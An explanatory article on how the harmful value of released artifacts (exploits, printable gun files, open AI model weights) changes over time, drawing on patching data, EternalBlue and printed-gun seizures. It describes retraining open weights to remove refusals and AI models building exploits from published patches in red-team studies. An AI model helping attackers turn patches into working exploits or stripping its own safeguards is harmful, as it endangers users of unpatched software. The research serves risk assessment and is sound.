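# How Fast Dangerous Released Artifacts Lose Their Harmful Value

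## What it means for a released artifact to lose its harmful value

A dangerous released artifact is a public digital file, or set of files, that some people can use to do harm. Examples include software exploits, designs for printable guns and the weights of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it, so nobody can be sure of removing every copy. An artifact's harmful value is the harm people can still do with it at a given time. This value can shrink over the years even if copies remain, but it can also hold steady or grow.

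### Three artifacts and their copies

An exploit is a method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw in software. An attacker who successfully uses an exploit on a computer running the flawed software can steal data or take control of the machine. The software's maker responds with a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while no fix exists, and an n-day once the fix is public but some users haven't installed it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency developed, leaked in April 2017, a month after Microsoft published a patch. In May, the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 300,000 computers.

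A printable gun file is a digital design for a firearm or its parts. Someone with a 3D printer can use the file to make the parts and then assemble them. Defense Distributed published an early and famous example, a pistol called the Liberator, in May 2013.

An AI model's weights are the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed provider. Developers add safeguards to both kinds to stop them from helping with harm. They train the models to refuse some requests and, where they control the service, monitor use and ban accounts. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware avoids the monitoring and bans, and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

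A takedown achieves little once copies have spread, as happened with the plans for the Liberator. The US State Department told Defense Distributed to remove the plans, and the group's founder, Cody Wilson, complied. Smithsonian Magazine reported that people had already downloaded them 100,000 times in the first two days. Popular Science (2013) quoted Wilson as saying "we win" and reported that copies were also on the file-hosting service Mega and the file-sharing site Pirate Bay.

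The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for model weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which is a real barrier for many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the developer of a closed model can quickly cut off access to it, which no developer can do with weights that are already on other people's disks.

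The number of surviving copies is separate from how much harm people can do with them. A copy of EternalBlue made today is identical to one from 2017, but it has lost most of its targets because it doesn't work on computers that have the patch. Breaking harm into parts helps show what has changed in such a case.

### A formula for harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms: how often someone sets a harmful sequence of events in motion, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the first term into the number of people who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They do so because AI can affect the two separately, by drawing in less skilled attackers and by letting each attacker work faster. With those two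 numbers merged again, a monthly version reads:

harm per month = attempts per month × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month with some artifact, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million a month.

The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attack has several steps and all of them must work. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 40% chance of reaching the valuable data, then a 10% chance of getting it out unnoticed, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. A defender who halves any one of those chances reduces the total to 1%.

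For a rare catastrophe, such as a deliberate epidemic, the formula gives an average over many possible months, nearly all of which would pass without harm. This average is a poor forecast for any particular month, but it can still be used to compare situations. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, similarly defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. In that proposal, a model's risk can therefore change with the conditions in which people deploy it. The same is true of an exploit or a gun file. Of the formula's three terms, the attempts and the damage depend mainly on the people and machines around the artifact, and the chance of success depends partly on them.

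### Four ways harmful value changes

Four kinds of event can change the terms of the formula after a release. The table applies each one separately to the invented case above, with damage per success held at $50,000.

| What happens | Attempts per month with this artifact | Chance of success | Harm per month with this artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 |
| Owners fix half of the targets | 1,000 | 1% | $500,000 |
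| A better tool draws most users away | 100 | 2% | $100,000 |
| Defences adapt | 1,000 | 0.5% | $250,000 |
| Equipment and know-how get cheaper | 3,000 | 3% | $4,500,000 |

Patches reduce an exploit's harmful value by fixing its targets. The exploit no longer works on patched computers, so an attacker who tries machines at random fails more often. This remedy works only when the artifact depends on a specific flaw that somebody can repair, as an exploit does by definition. A printed gun depends on no such flaw, and a general-purpose model can help with so many different tasks that no single repair would make it harmless.

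A better tool, by contrast, leaves the old artifact as effective as before, but people choose the old one less often. If they lost access to the newer tool, for instance because its provider banned their accounts, they could go back to the old one and succeed as often as they used to.

Defences can adapt even while the underlying weakness remains. A company that cannot patch an old machine may still be able to monitor its network traffic and cut off an intruder. In biology, a firm that makes DNA to order can check each requested sequence and refuse a dangerous one, whatever advice the customer got from a model. Backups and emergency plans reduce the last term of the formula by limiting the damage from a successful attack. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose a test for releasing a model in which the same capability can be acceptable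 or unacceptable, depending on how well the society that receives it can withstand and recover from harm.

A released artifact can also gain harmful value as equipment gets cheaper and know-how becomes easier to obtain. With better printers and clearer instructions, people who would once have failed to make a gun from an old file may succeed. Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest AI models takes substantial computing power and skill, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced users. But once a skilled team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it without repeating the work. More people can then attempt harm, even though the original developer has released nothing new.

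These changes often happen together, and their effects multiply. If patches halve the chance of success while the number of attempts triples, harm rises by half. Something like this happened with EternalBlue. The number of vulnerable computers had been falling since Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but the leak in April gave many more people access to the exploit, and the worst damage came afterwards.

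### Half-life and exponential decay

For exploits there is a convenient measure of how fast the targets disappear. The half-life of a vulnerability is the time until half of the vulnerable systems have been fixed. If owners keep fixing the same fraction of the remaining systems in each equal period, the number left follows a curve called exponential decay:

share still vulnerable after t days = (1/2)^(t / half-life)

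In *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, Kandek (2009), chief technology officer of the security company Qualys, reports a half-life of about 30 days for critical vulnerabilities, based on the company's 2008 scans of its customers' networks. At that rate, 1/128 of the machines, or 0.8%, should still be vulnerable after seven months, which is about seven half-lives. Qualys had expected less than 1% to remain, but the scans showed the share levelling off at between 5% and 10%, roughly six to thirteen times what the formula predicts. Some owners had forgotten the machines or could not update them, and others kept installing new machines from old copies of the software, which brought the flaw back.

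*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses the same curve but with a daily rate, β, instead of a half-life. The share of systems with the patch after t days is 1 − e^(−βt). The paper sets β to 1/144, which gives a half-life of about 100 days. The 30-day and 100-day half-lives differ because they come from different data and different populations of machines, and measured patching rates vary considerably more than that.

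A half-life describes how quickly vulnerable targets disappear, but harm also depends on what attackers do. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) examines the daily chance that someone exploits a given flaw. A simple exponential model treats that chance as constant, but records of known exploitation fit a declining chance better. At the steeper end of the paper's recommended range, the chance on day 90 is about one-tenth of the chance on day 1. An exploit could therefore lose harmful value faster than the count of unpatched machines suggests, because attackers lose interest as well. It could also lose value more slowly if the machines that stay unpatched belong to hospitals or factories where each successful attack does unusual damage.

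### Capability, lead and baseline

There is no comparable count for a general-purpose AI model, because there is no fixed set of flawed machines that could be repaired to make the model harmless. Discussions of how a model ages focus instead on what it can do and what alternatives people can get.

A model's absolute capability is what it lets a person do, whatever else is available. Its lead is how far it exceeds the best alternative that the same person could get, measured in capability or in months. A closed model whose safeguards hold is not an alternative for someone who wants help with a crime, however strong it is. For that person, an open model could be well behind the best closed models and still have a lead, because the alternatives are search engines, textbooks and other open models.

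The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders' preparation window runs from a capability's first appearance to its availability without safeguards. This window can be shorter than the lag if someone defeats the closed model's safeguards or steals its weights.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing how much open models add to the misuse already possible with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that repeats what a public encyclopedia contains adds little risk by this measure, even if the information is dangerous.

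Whether a released artifact has lost its harmful value depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that AI companies could use, including unaided human performance, the world at some earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into fixed and moving ones. A fixed baseline stays at one date, such as the world before modern AI. A moving baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it advances with each new one. Developers do not consistently say which kind they mean, so two developers who both report a "small" marginal risk could be making quite different claims.

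The earlier example of the invented criminals shows why this matters for an ageing model. Suppose that a new tool doubles the chance of success to 4%, and that 900 of the 1,000 monthly attempts move to it. The harm people do with the old model falls from $1 million a month to $100,000. The harm they do with the new tool is 900 × 0.04 × $50,000, or $1.8 million, so total harm nearly doubles to $1.9 million. The old model now accounts for about 5% of that, and deleting every copy of it would achieve very little.

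In practice, fewer people might switch. Williams and colleagues note that someone with harmful intent may not know which model would help most, or may find it troublesome to change. But those who do switch will mostly have found a tool that serves them better, so this kind of replacement lowers the open-weight model's share of the harm but gives no reason by itself to expect less harm in total. By contrast, once a patch removes a flaw from a machine, no exploit for that flaw works there.

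## Exploits lose targets as patches spread

An exploit usually begins as a secret that a few people use. The software's maker then learns of the flaw and publishes a patch. While owners are still installing the patch, more attackers work out how to use the flaw. Years later, only a few neglected machines may remain as targets. These stages do not always come in this order.

### EternalBlue, from secret tool to mass attacks

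The US National Security Agency had secretly used EternalBlue for years when Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited on 14 March 2017. The flaw was now an n-day for anyone running a supported version of Windows, meaning they could install a fix. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry began using it to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya followed on 27 June. Several governments attribute NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. Estimates of the damage it caused reach $10 billion.

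The leak raised the number of attempts so sharply because the exploit's previous holder was an intelligence agency, with a limited list of targets and good reasons to stay unnoticed. From April, anyone with moderate skill could use it to attack anyone.

The patch protected people unevenly. Microsoft had stopped issuing free updates for Windows XP, and offered the public a patch for it only after WannaCry had started. NotPetya stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to other machines, so a single unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network. In August 2018, almost 17 months after the original patch, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC halted production at several plants because a variant of WannaCry had come in with newly installed equipment and spread to machines that still lacked the fix.

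### How long secret flaws last

EternalBlue's long period of secrecy may not have been unusual. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the flaws behind them were still unknown to the public. They estimated that a flaw becomes public an average of 6.9 years after the exploit's makers discover it. About a quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years would mean a half-life of about 4.8 years.

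Ablon and Bogart also estimated that after a year, outsiders have found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. This figure depends heavily on how often the stockpile's owner checks for flaws that have become public and discards them. It was below 1% with a check every 90 days, and 40% when all 14 years were treated as a single interval.

Governments care about these figures because they must decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. If rivals rarely find the same flaw, secrecy does the public less harm. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample was small and possibly unusual, and that public disclosure is only a stand-in for what critics of secrecy fear most, a foreign agency finding the flaw and also keeping quiet. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*,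 Brown, a seller at the company Exodus, disputed the long average and put it nearer to one year, with a maximum of three. In Ablon and Bogart's own data, the exploits that their private group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, so he and the study may partly be describing different kinds of exploits.

A secret exploit can also stop working by accident. Programmers sometimes rewrite code for other reasons and remove a flaw they never noticed, which leaves the exploit useful only against older versions. When a maker abandons a product, however, nobody will ever patch its remaining flaws, which Ablon and Bogart call "immortal".

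Anyone who wants a dependable supply of working exploits has to keep replacing them. A later RAND study estimated that one programme would need to spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working cyber weapons. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the flaws will last.

### How quickly owners install patches

Once a patch is public, researchers can track a group of vulnerable machines and count how many remain unpatched each day or week. Plotting the percentage still unpatched gives a survival curve, which starts at or near 100% and falls as owners install the patch.

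*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly patches spread across 8.4 million Windows computers whose users had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. The data covered five years and 1,593 security flaws in ten common programs, including web browsers, media players and document readers. For the median flaw, half of the vulnerable computers had the patch after 45 days. Exploits usually appeared much earlier, when a median of at most 14% of computers had the patch. All but one of the exploits that the researchers linked to real attacks appeared while more than half of the computers were still vulnerable.

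Some users and programs did much better. Security analysts took a median of 18 days to patch half of their vulnerable computers, and software developers took 24. Google's Chrome browser, which updated automatically, was the only one of the ten programs whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than nine in ten groups of flaws.

As a rough illustration, if the share of computers vulnerable to EternalBlue had halved every 45 days after the patch, about 40% would still have been vulnerable when WannaCry appeared and 20% when NotPetya did. The real shares may have been quite different, since Nappa and colleagues measured patching in applications and EternalBlue attacked Windows itself.

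Companies with large networks tend to patch more slowly. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) drew on more than 3 billion records of flaws at over 500 organisations. The data came from Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding what to patch first. At 12 firms the study used as examples, half of the flaws were gone after 90 days. But Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, another vendor's account of the same report, gives a half-life of 159 days across all of the organisations.

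Newer figures cover the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Qualys analysed how its customers dealt with the listed flaws and gave the results to the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Qualys's head of threat research reports that 35% of cases, each being one flaw on one machine, were still open 28 days after the flaw joined the list in 2025, up from 27% a year earlier.

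Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives more points on the curve for the critical flaws on the list. Some organisations had already installed the patch by the day of listing, so 85% of cases were open that day. The share fell to 63% after one week, 33% after three weeks and 12% after 90 days. By these figures, the open cases halved about every 16 days during the first three weeks, but only about every 47 days from then to day 90. The decline was therefore not exponential, since an exponential curve has a constant half-life.

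| Source | Who supplied the data | What they counted | Time to fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nappa and colleagues | Symantec, a vendor | Flaws in ten Windows programs | 45 days (median flaw) |
| Cyentia | Kenna Security, a vendor | All observed flaws, 12 example firms | 90 days |
| Empirical Security | Kenna Security, a vendor | All observed flaws, over 500 organisations | 159 days |
| Qualys | Qualys, a vendor | Critical flaws known to be under attack, 2025 | Between one and three weeks after listing |

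Qualys's customers appear to patch faster than the others because the count includes only flaws that CISA has told everyone to fix, and because it measures time from the listing, which may come long after the patch. All of these companies have customers who pay for help with security, so their samples leave out many organisations that don't. The companies also have products to sell, and while Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap, Qualys sells automated patching.

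The share of open cases rose in 2025 even though organisations closed more cases than ever, according to Abbasi, who reports that cases linked to the CISA list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth comes from Qualys covering more organisations. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a vendor's summary of the Verizon report, reports that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

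### Why the last machines take so long

Cyentia's 12 firms left more flaws open than the half-life formula predicts, as Qualys's customers had in 2008. With a half-life of 90 days, the share of flaws still open after a year should be:

(1/2)^(365/90) = 0.06, or 6%

The firms actually had 18% still open, three times as many. The simplest explanation is that some machines get patched much faster than others. Suppose two-thirds of the flaws are on machines where flaws have a half-life of 55 days, and the other third are on machines where the half-life is 400 days. These invented numbers reproduce both of Cyentia's figures.

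| Days since the start | Still open with one 90-day half-life | Still open with a fast and a slow group |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 50% |
| 180 | 25% | 31% |
| 365 | 6% | 18% |
| 730 | 0.4% | 9% |

Both curves pass through 50% on day 90, so the half-life alone doesn't distinguish them. By the end of the first year, almost all the flaws still open in the second case belong to the slow group, and from then on the curve falls at that group's rate. After two years, the mixed population has about 26 times as many open flaws as the simple formula predicts. Statisticians call this kind of curve heavy-tailed.

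The slow group, according to Qualys, includes forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office, equipment that staff installed without telling anyone, and systems whose repair somebody keeps postponing. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building business software, the average time to close a case was 5.4 times the median because a minority of cases stayed open for so long. Empirical Security warns that an average that includes only closed cases hides part of this problem. A company can improve that average by doing the easy repairs first, even if it never does the hard ones.

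Other machines stay unpatched longer because their makers rarely release updates. In the nine product categories that RAND compared, the average interval between minor updates ranged from 20 days for mobile phones to 178 days for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. An operator may also have to wait for a planned shutdown before installing an update. The share of flaws left open also varies by maker for ordinary business software. In Cyentia's data, 22% of the flaws observed in Microsoft products were open, compared with 69% in Oracle products.

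A patched machine can also become vulnerable again. Nappa and colleagues describe how a printer driver may install an old copy of Adobe Reader so that the user can read the manual. Even if the user also has a fully updated copy and never opens the old one, an attacker can make a malicious file run in the old one. Programs also share code. The researchers found 80 flaws that each affected two applications, and the two patches came out as much as 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. The first patch revealed a flaw to attackers that the second application still had.

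### Why old exploits stay useful to criminals

A criminal who wants money rarely needs a particular victim. It takes little effort to scan the internet for vulnerable machines and reuse an exploit that someone else has written and tested. Even if only one in a thousand of 100 million machines is still vulnerable, 100,000 targets remain.

An attacker also needs only one way into an organisation. Suppose a company has 200 computers, each with an independent 1% chance of lacking a patch. The chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The company could have the patch on 99% of its machines and still be open to the exploit. How much this helps the attacker depends on what the unpatched machine can reach. NotPetya did severe damage partly by using stolen passwords to spread from one machine to others.

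This helps explain why flaws stay in use for so long. Zafran relays Verizon's finding that 48% of the flaws on the CISA list are under attack almost all the time. Of these, 80% entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities before 2024. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the AI experiments described below.

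A spy who wants files from one well-run bank gains nothing from 100,000 unpatched machines elsewhere. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep up with their patches, and can use older flaws against those that do not. An exploit can therefore become worthless to an intelligence agency within weeks of a patch and still earn money for criminals years later.

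### How a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

A patch changes the code at or near the flaw, so an attacker who compares the software before and after the update can see what changed and work out what the flaw was. Security specialists call this patch diffing. It is easier when the maker publishes the source code, but it is also possible with only the finished program.

Publishing a fix therefore begins to remove targets, but it also gives attackers a guide to those that are left. For a long time attackers were slow to use that guide, because few people had the skill to turn a code change into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Ablon and Bogart found that even the specialists in their sample needed a median of 22 days to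 write an exploit for a flaw they had already identified.

The half-life formula makes it possible to estimate what a faster attacker gains. If owners patch at a constant rate and an exploit appears t days after the patch, the average machine is exposed to it for this many days:

exposed days = (half-life / 0.693) × (1/2)^(t / half-life)

With a 45-day half-life and an exploit on day 59, the formula gives 26 days of exposure. If the exploit appears on day 1, exposure rises to 64 days, and owners would have to cut the half-life to about 19 days to bring it back to 26. The formula leaves out the heavy tail, which adds exposure in both cases.

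### What AI models can do with a patch

Xiao and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much of this work language models can do alone. They first used 18 recent fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Each model received the code change, the name of the component, the severity rating from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and builds of the software from before and after the fix. Without internet access, the model had to make the old build crash without crashing the new one, and then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file it should not have been able to reach.

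Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, caused the right crash for 14 of the 18 fixes and built working exploits for 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, two older models produced one each, and the other two produced none. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release that fixed the first flaw Mythos Preview exploited.

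The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs and an automatic reconstruction of the code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws and used 8 to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models completed an exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those.

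Both tests cover only part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against a separate copy of one component instead of the whole browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker would still have to find victims, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. Anthropic also turned off its safeguards for the tests, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble getting the same help.

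Safeguards matter less when the model is open-weight. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names it as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the group gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but no ordinary user had yet received.

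GLM-5.3 had to attack the complete Firefox browser by building a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It received the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public by the release date. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study, explains that Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. It received no further help after a first instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached users.

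GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preparing the test environment and earlier trials. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider of the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the task.

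To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model had to combine the flaw revealed by the published fix with a second, unpublished one, because Firefox's other protections would have stopped the first. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Firefox 159 removed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. The group also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed.

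Anthropic's study shows how quickly the best closed model of the time could work, including on software without public source code. Epoch AI's study shows that, a few months later, a model anyone can download could do a related task against a complete browser. Neither study shows how many criminals do this or how often they would succeed outside a test.

The value of a fast exploit also depends on the patch gap. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, typically offers an update to 90% of a customer's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update. The Firefox fixes in their sample were released a median of 19 days after they were published. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates,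 which removes most of that delay but would not have stopped a model that can write an exploit in 12 hours.

A Firefox update leaves one exploit with fewer targets, but GLM-5.3 can start trying to build another from the next fix Mozilla publishes. Programmes that give defenders early access to strong models can increase the number of public fixes, since every flaw the defenders find leads to another one. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

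### When attacks begin in practice

If AI has already made exploits much quicker to produce, attacks should be starting sooner after a flaw becomes public. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked this using records from VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws and sells information about them. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to the list in the first half of 2026. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. At a 45-day half-life, 29% of targets would remain after 80 days and 16% after 120, so an attacker who starts at the new median would find almost twice as many targets as one who starts at the old median.

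Other figures in the same records show less change. In 23.4% of cases, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.9% in 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were being published. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous half-year, while the number of exploited flaws grew by 10%. Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI so far has been real but modest.

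Qualys cites a much more alarming estimate, by Google and Mandiant, that the average time to exploit fell to minus seven days in 2025, which would mean that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull this mean far down. One flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, for example, was in use 110 days before its disclosure. VulnCheck's median gives such cases no extra weight, and it comes from a different list. Both figures can be correct, because attackers use some flaws before anyone else knows about them and start exploiting many others only months after publication.

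Garrity's data also end in June 2026, two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and four months before the wave of critical flaws that Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls "Black October". Evidence of an attack often surfaces months after a flaw is published, so the counts for 2026 are likely to rise.

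## Printable gun files do not expire

EternalBlue lost most of its targets because Microsoft could change Windows, but no comparable update can protect people from printed guns. Body armour protects some police officers and soldiers, and better emergency surgery saves some of the wounded, but neither reaches a whole population.

The printers, plastic and hardware a maker needs are also hard to withdraw, because hobbyists, schools and engineers buy them for ordinary reasons. A design that worked with them in one year will generally still work ten years later. Someone who has the file doesn't need its designer to keep a server running or renew a licence.

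In July 2021, British officers arrested a man who had the files for a printed gun and some of its parts. The UK's National Crime Agency (2026) reports that its firearms experts used those files to print the missing parts, and that the finished gun fired. A court sentenced the man to four and a half years in prison in August 2026. The arrest stopped him from finishing the gun but did not affect what others could do with the same files.

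### The Liberator and its successors

The Liberator fires a single shot and is made almost entirely of plastic. Police agencies and researchers who tested it concluded that it could seriously injure both the shooter and the target. Designers soon tried to improve on it.

*Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) catalogued 2,133 entries for printed-gun designs found on ordinary websites between 2021 and April 2023. More than 70 were for the original Liberator and its variants, so the file was still easy to find ten years after the takedown. But fully printed guns like the Liberator were the smallest of the catalogue's three groups, with 270 entries. About 320 entries were for hybrids, which combine printed and metal parts, and the other 1,544 were for printed frames that people complete with factory-made gun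 parts. New postings of fully printed designs surged in 2020 and then fell steeply. The researchers think they fell mainly because such guns are less reliable.

The guns that police find follow the same pattern. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) covers 186 cases from around the world, dating from 2014 to August 2023. Fully printed guns appeared in 14 cases, hybrids in 64 and guns with factory-made parts in 87. One semi-automatic hybrid, released by its designer in 2020, appeared in 46 cases, more than three times as many as all the fully printed designs together. Cases with fully printed guns still continued to increase, though more slowly than cases with the other kinds.

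The newer designs drew people away from the Liberator but left it as effective as before. Local law also influences which design people choose. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found guns with factory-made parts mostly in the United States, where federal law regulates only one main part of a gun. In Europe and Oceania, where laws control more of the parts, hybrids were the most common. If a government restricted the metal parts that hybrids need, some people might go back to a fully printed design, and the 2013 file would still work. An old exploit becomes useful again only where someone runs the flawed software again.

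### What makes old files more useful

EternalBlue did its worst damage within eleven weeks of leaking. Printed guns took much longer to become a noticeable problem. The number of cases in the worldwide collection stayed below ten a year until 2020 and then rose sharply.

Equipment is part of the explanation. Most of the printer models that Schaufelbühl and colleagues could identify in police seizures sell for less than 600 euros. A file only describes a shape, so a poor print of a good design may be useless. The researchers cite an experiment in which Liberators from an unsuitable type of printer started to break during assembly, and none could fire. Better cheap printers therefore help with old files as well as new ones.

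Designs and instructions have improved too. Volunteers now test many new guns and suggest changes before the designer publishes the files. Most of the instructions in the 2023 catalogue were text files of a few pages at most, but some manuals published since 2019 run to dozens of pages, and one has 194. This work mainly adds value to the new files, since a manual for one gun doesn't repair the weaknesses of another. But a person who has learned from an online group how to print reliably can use that skill on any design, including the oldest.

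The rise in cases therefore doesn't show that the Liberator became much more dangerous. The harm people can do with the whole collection of files has probably grown a good deal, while the Liberator's contribution has grown less and may have shrunk as people chose other designs.

### Controls on people, parts and printers

Nobody can recall the files, so governments try to control the other things people need to make a gun. This can work well for guns that depend on a commercial supplier. Polymer80 sold kits for assembling "ghost guns", which are hard to trace because they have no serial numbers. Everytown (2025), an American gun control group, reports that police recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulation. In Britain, criminals had been converting blank-firing pistols to fire real bullets. According to the National Crime Agency's *National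 Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), shootings with these guns are decreasing because the agency and its partners have reduced the supply. The same assessment finds that criminals are probably using more counterfeit firearms, partly because converted ones have become scarce.

A design that people share for free has no supplier to sue. Designers can also respond to a control by changing the gun. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a strong shift towards designs that need no government-regulated parts. A limit on ammunition is harder to design around and applies to old and new files alike, but where ammunition is on general sale, it also affects every lawful gun owner.

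*New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline*, from the campaign group Students Demand Action, describes a 2026 New York law that requires printers sold in the state to have software that can block the production of guns and gun parts. This is the closest equivalent to a patch for gun files, because it could make an unchanged file stop working on a particular printer. UNIDIR points out that such software needs constant updates to recognise new designs, that people can get around it, and that it may block harmless objects by mistake. People who plan to print guns also have every reason to avoid the software, for instance by using an older printer, whereas owners of vulnerable computers usually want the patch.

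Several countries, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, have made it a crime to possess or share printable gun files in some circumstances. According to the Home Office's *Firearms* (2026), the UK will do the same when a provision of a 2025 law takes effect. These bans leave most copies in circulation. Their main benefits are that they may discourage some people from trying to make a gun and that they let police step in before one is finished.

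### What the counts of printed guns measure

The best-known American figures come from Everytown, which asked city police departments about the guns they had recovered in crimes. Twenty cities had counted printed guns every year from 2020 to 2024. Those cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to the NPR report in Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). New York City alone recovered 33 in 2023 and 123 in 2024.

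More recent data from New York City cover both printed ghost guns and those built from kits. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that police seized 199 between 1 January and 10 August 2026. The totals for the same period were 304 in 2024 and 168 in 2025. A police spokesperson credited the fall since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits and restrictions on shipping ghost guns into the city, but said officers were still finding more printed ones. If so, the measures reduced the number of guns from suppliers but had less effect on the number printed from files.

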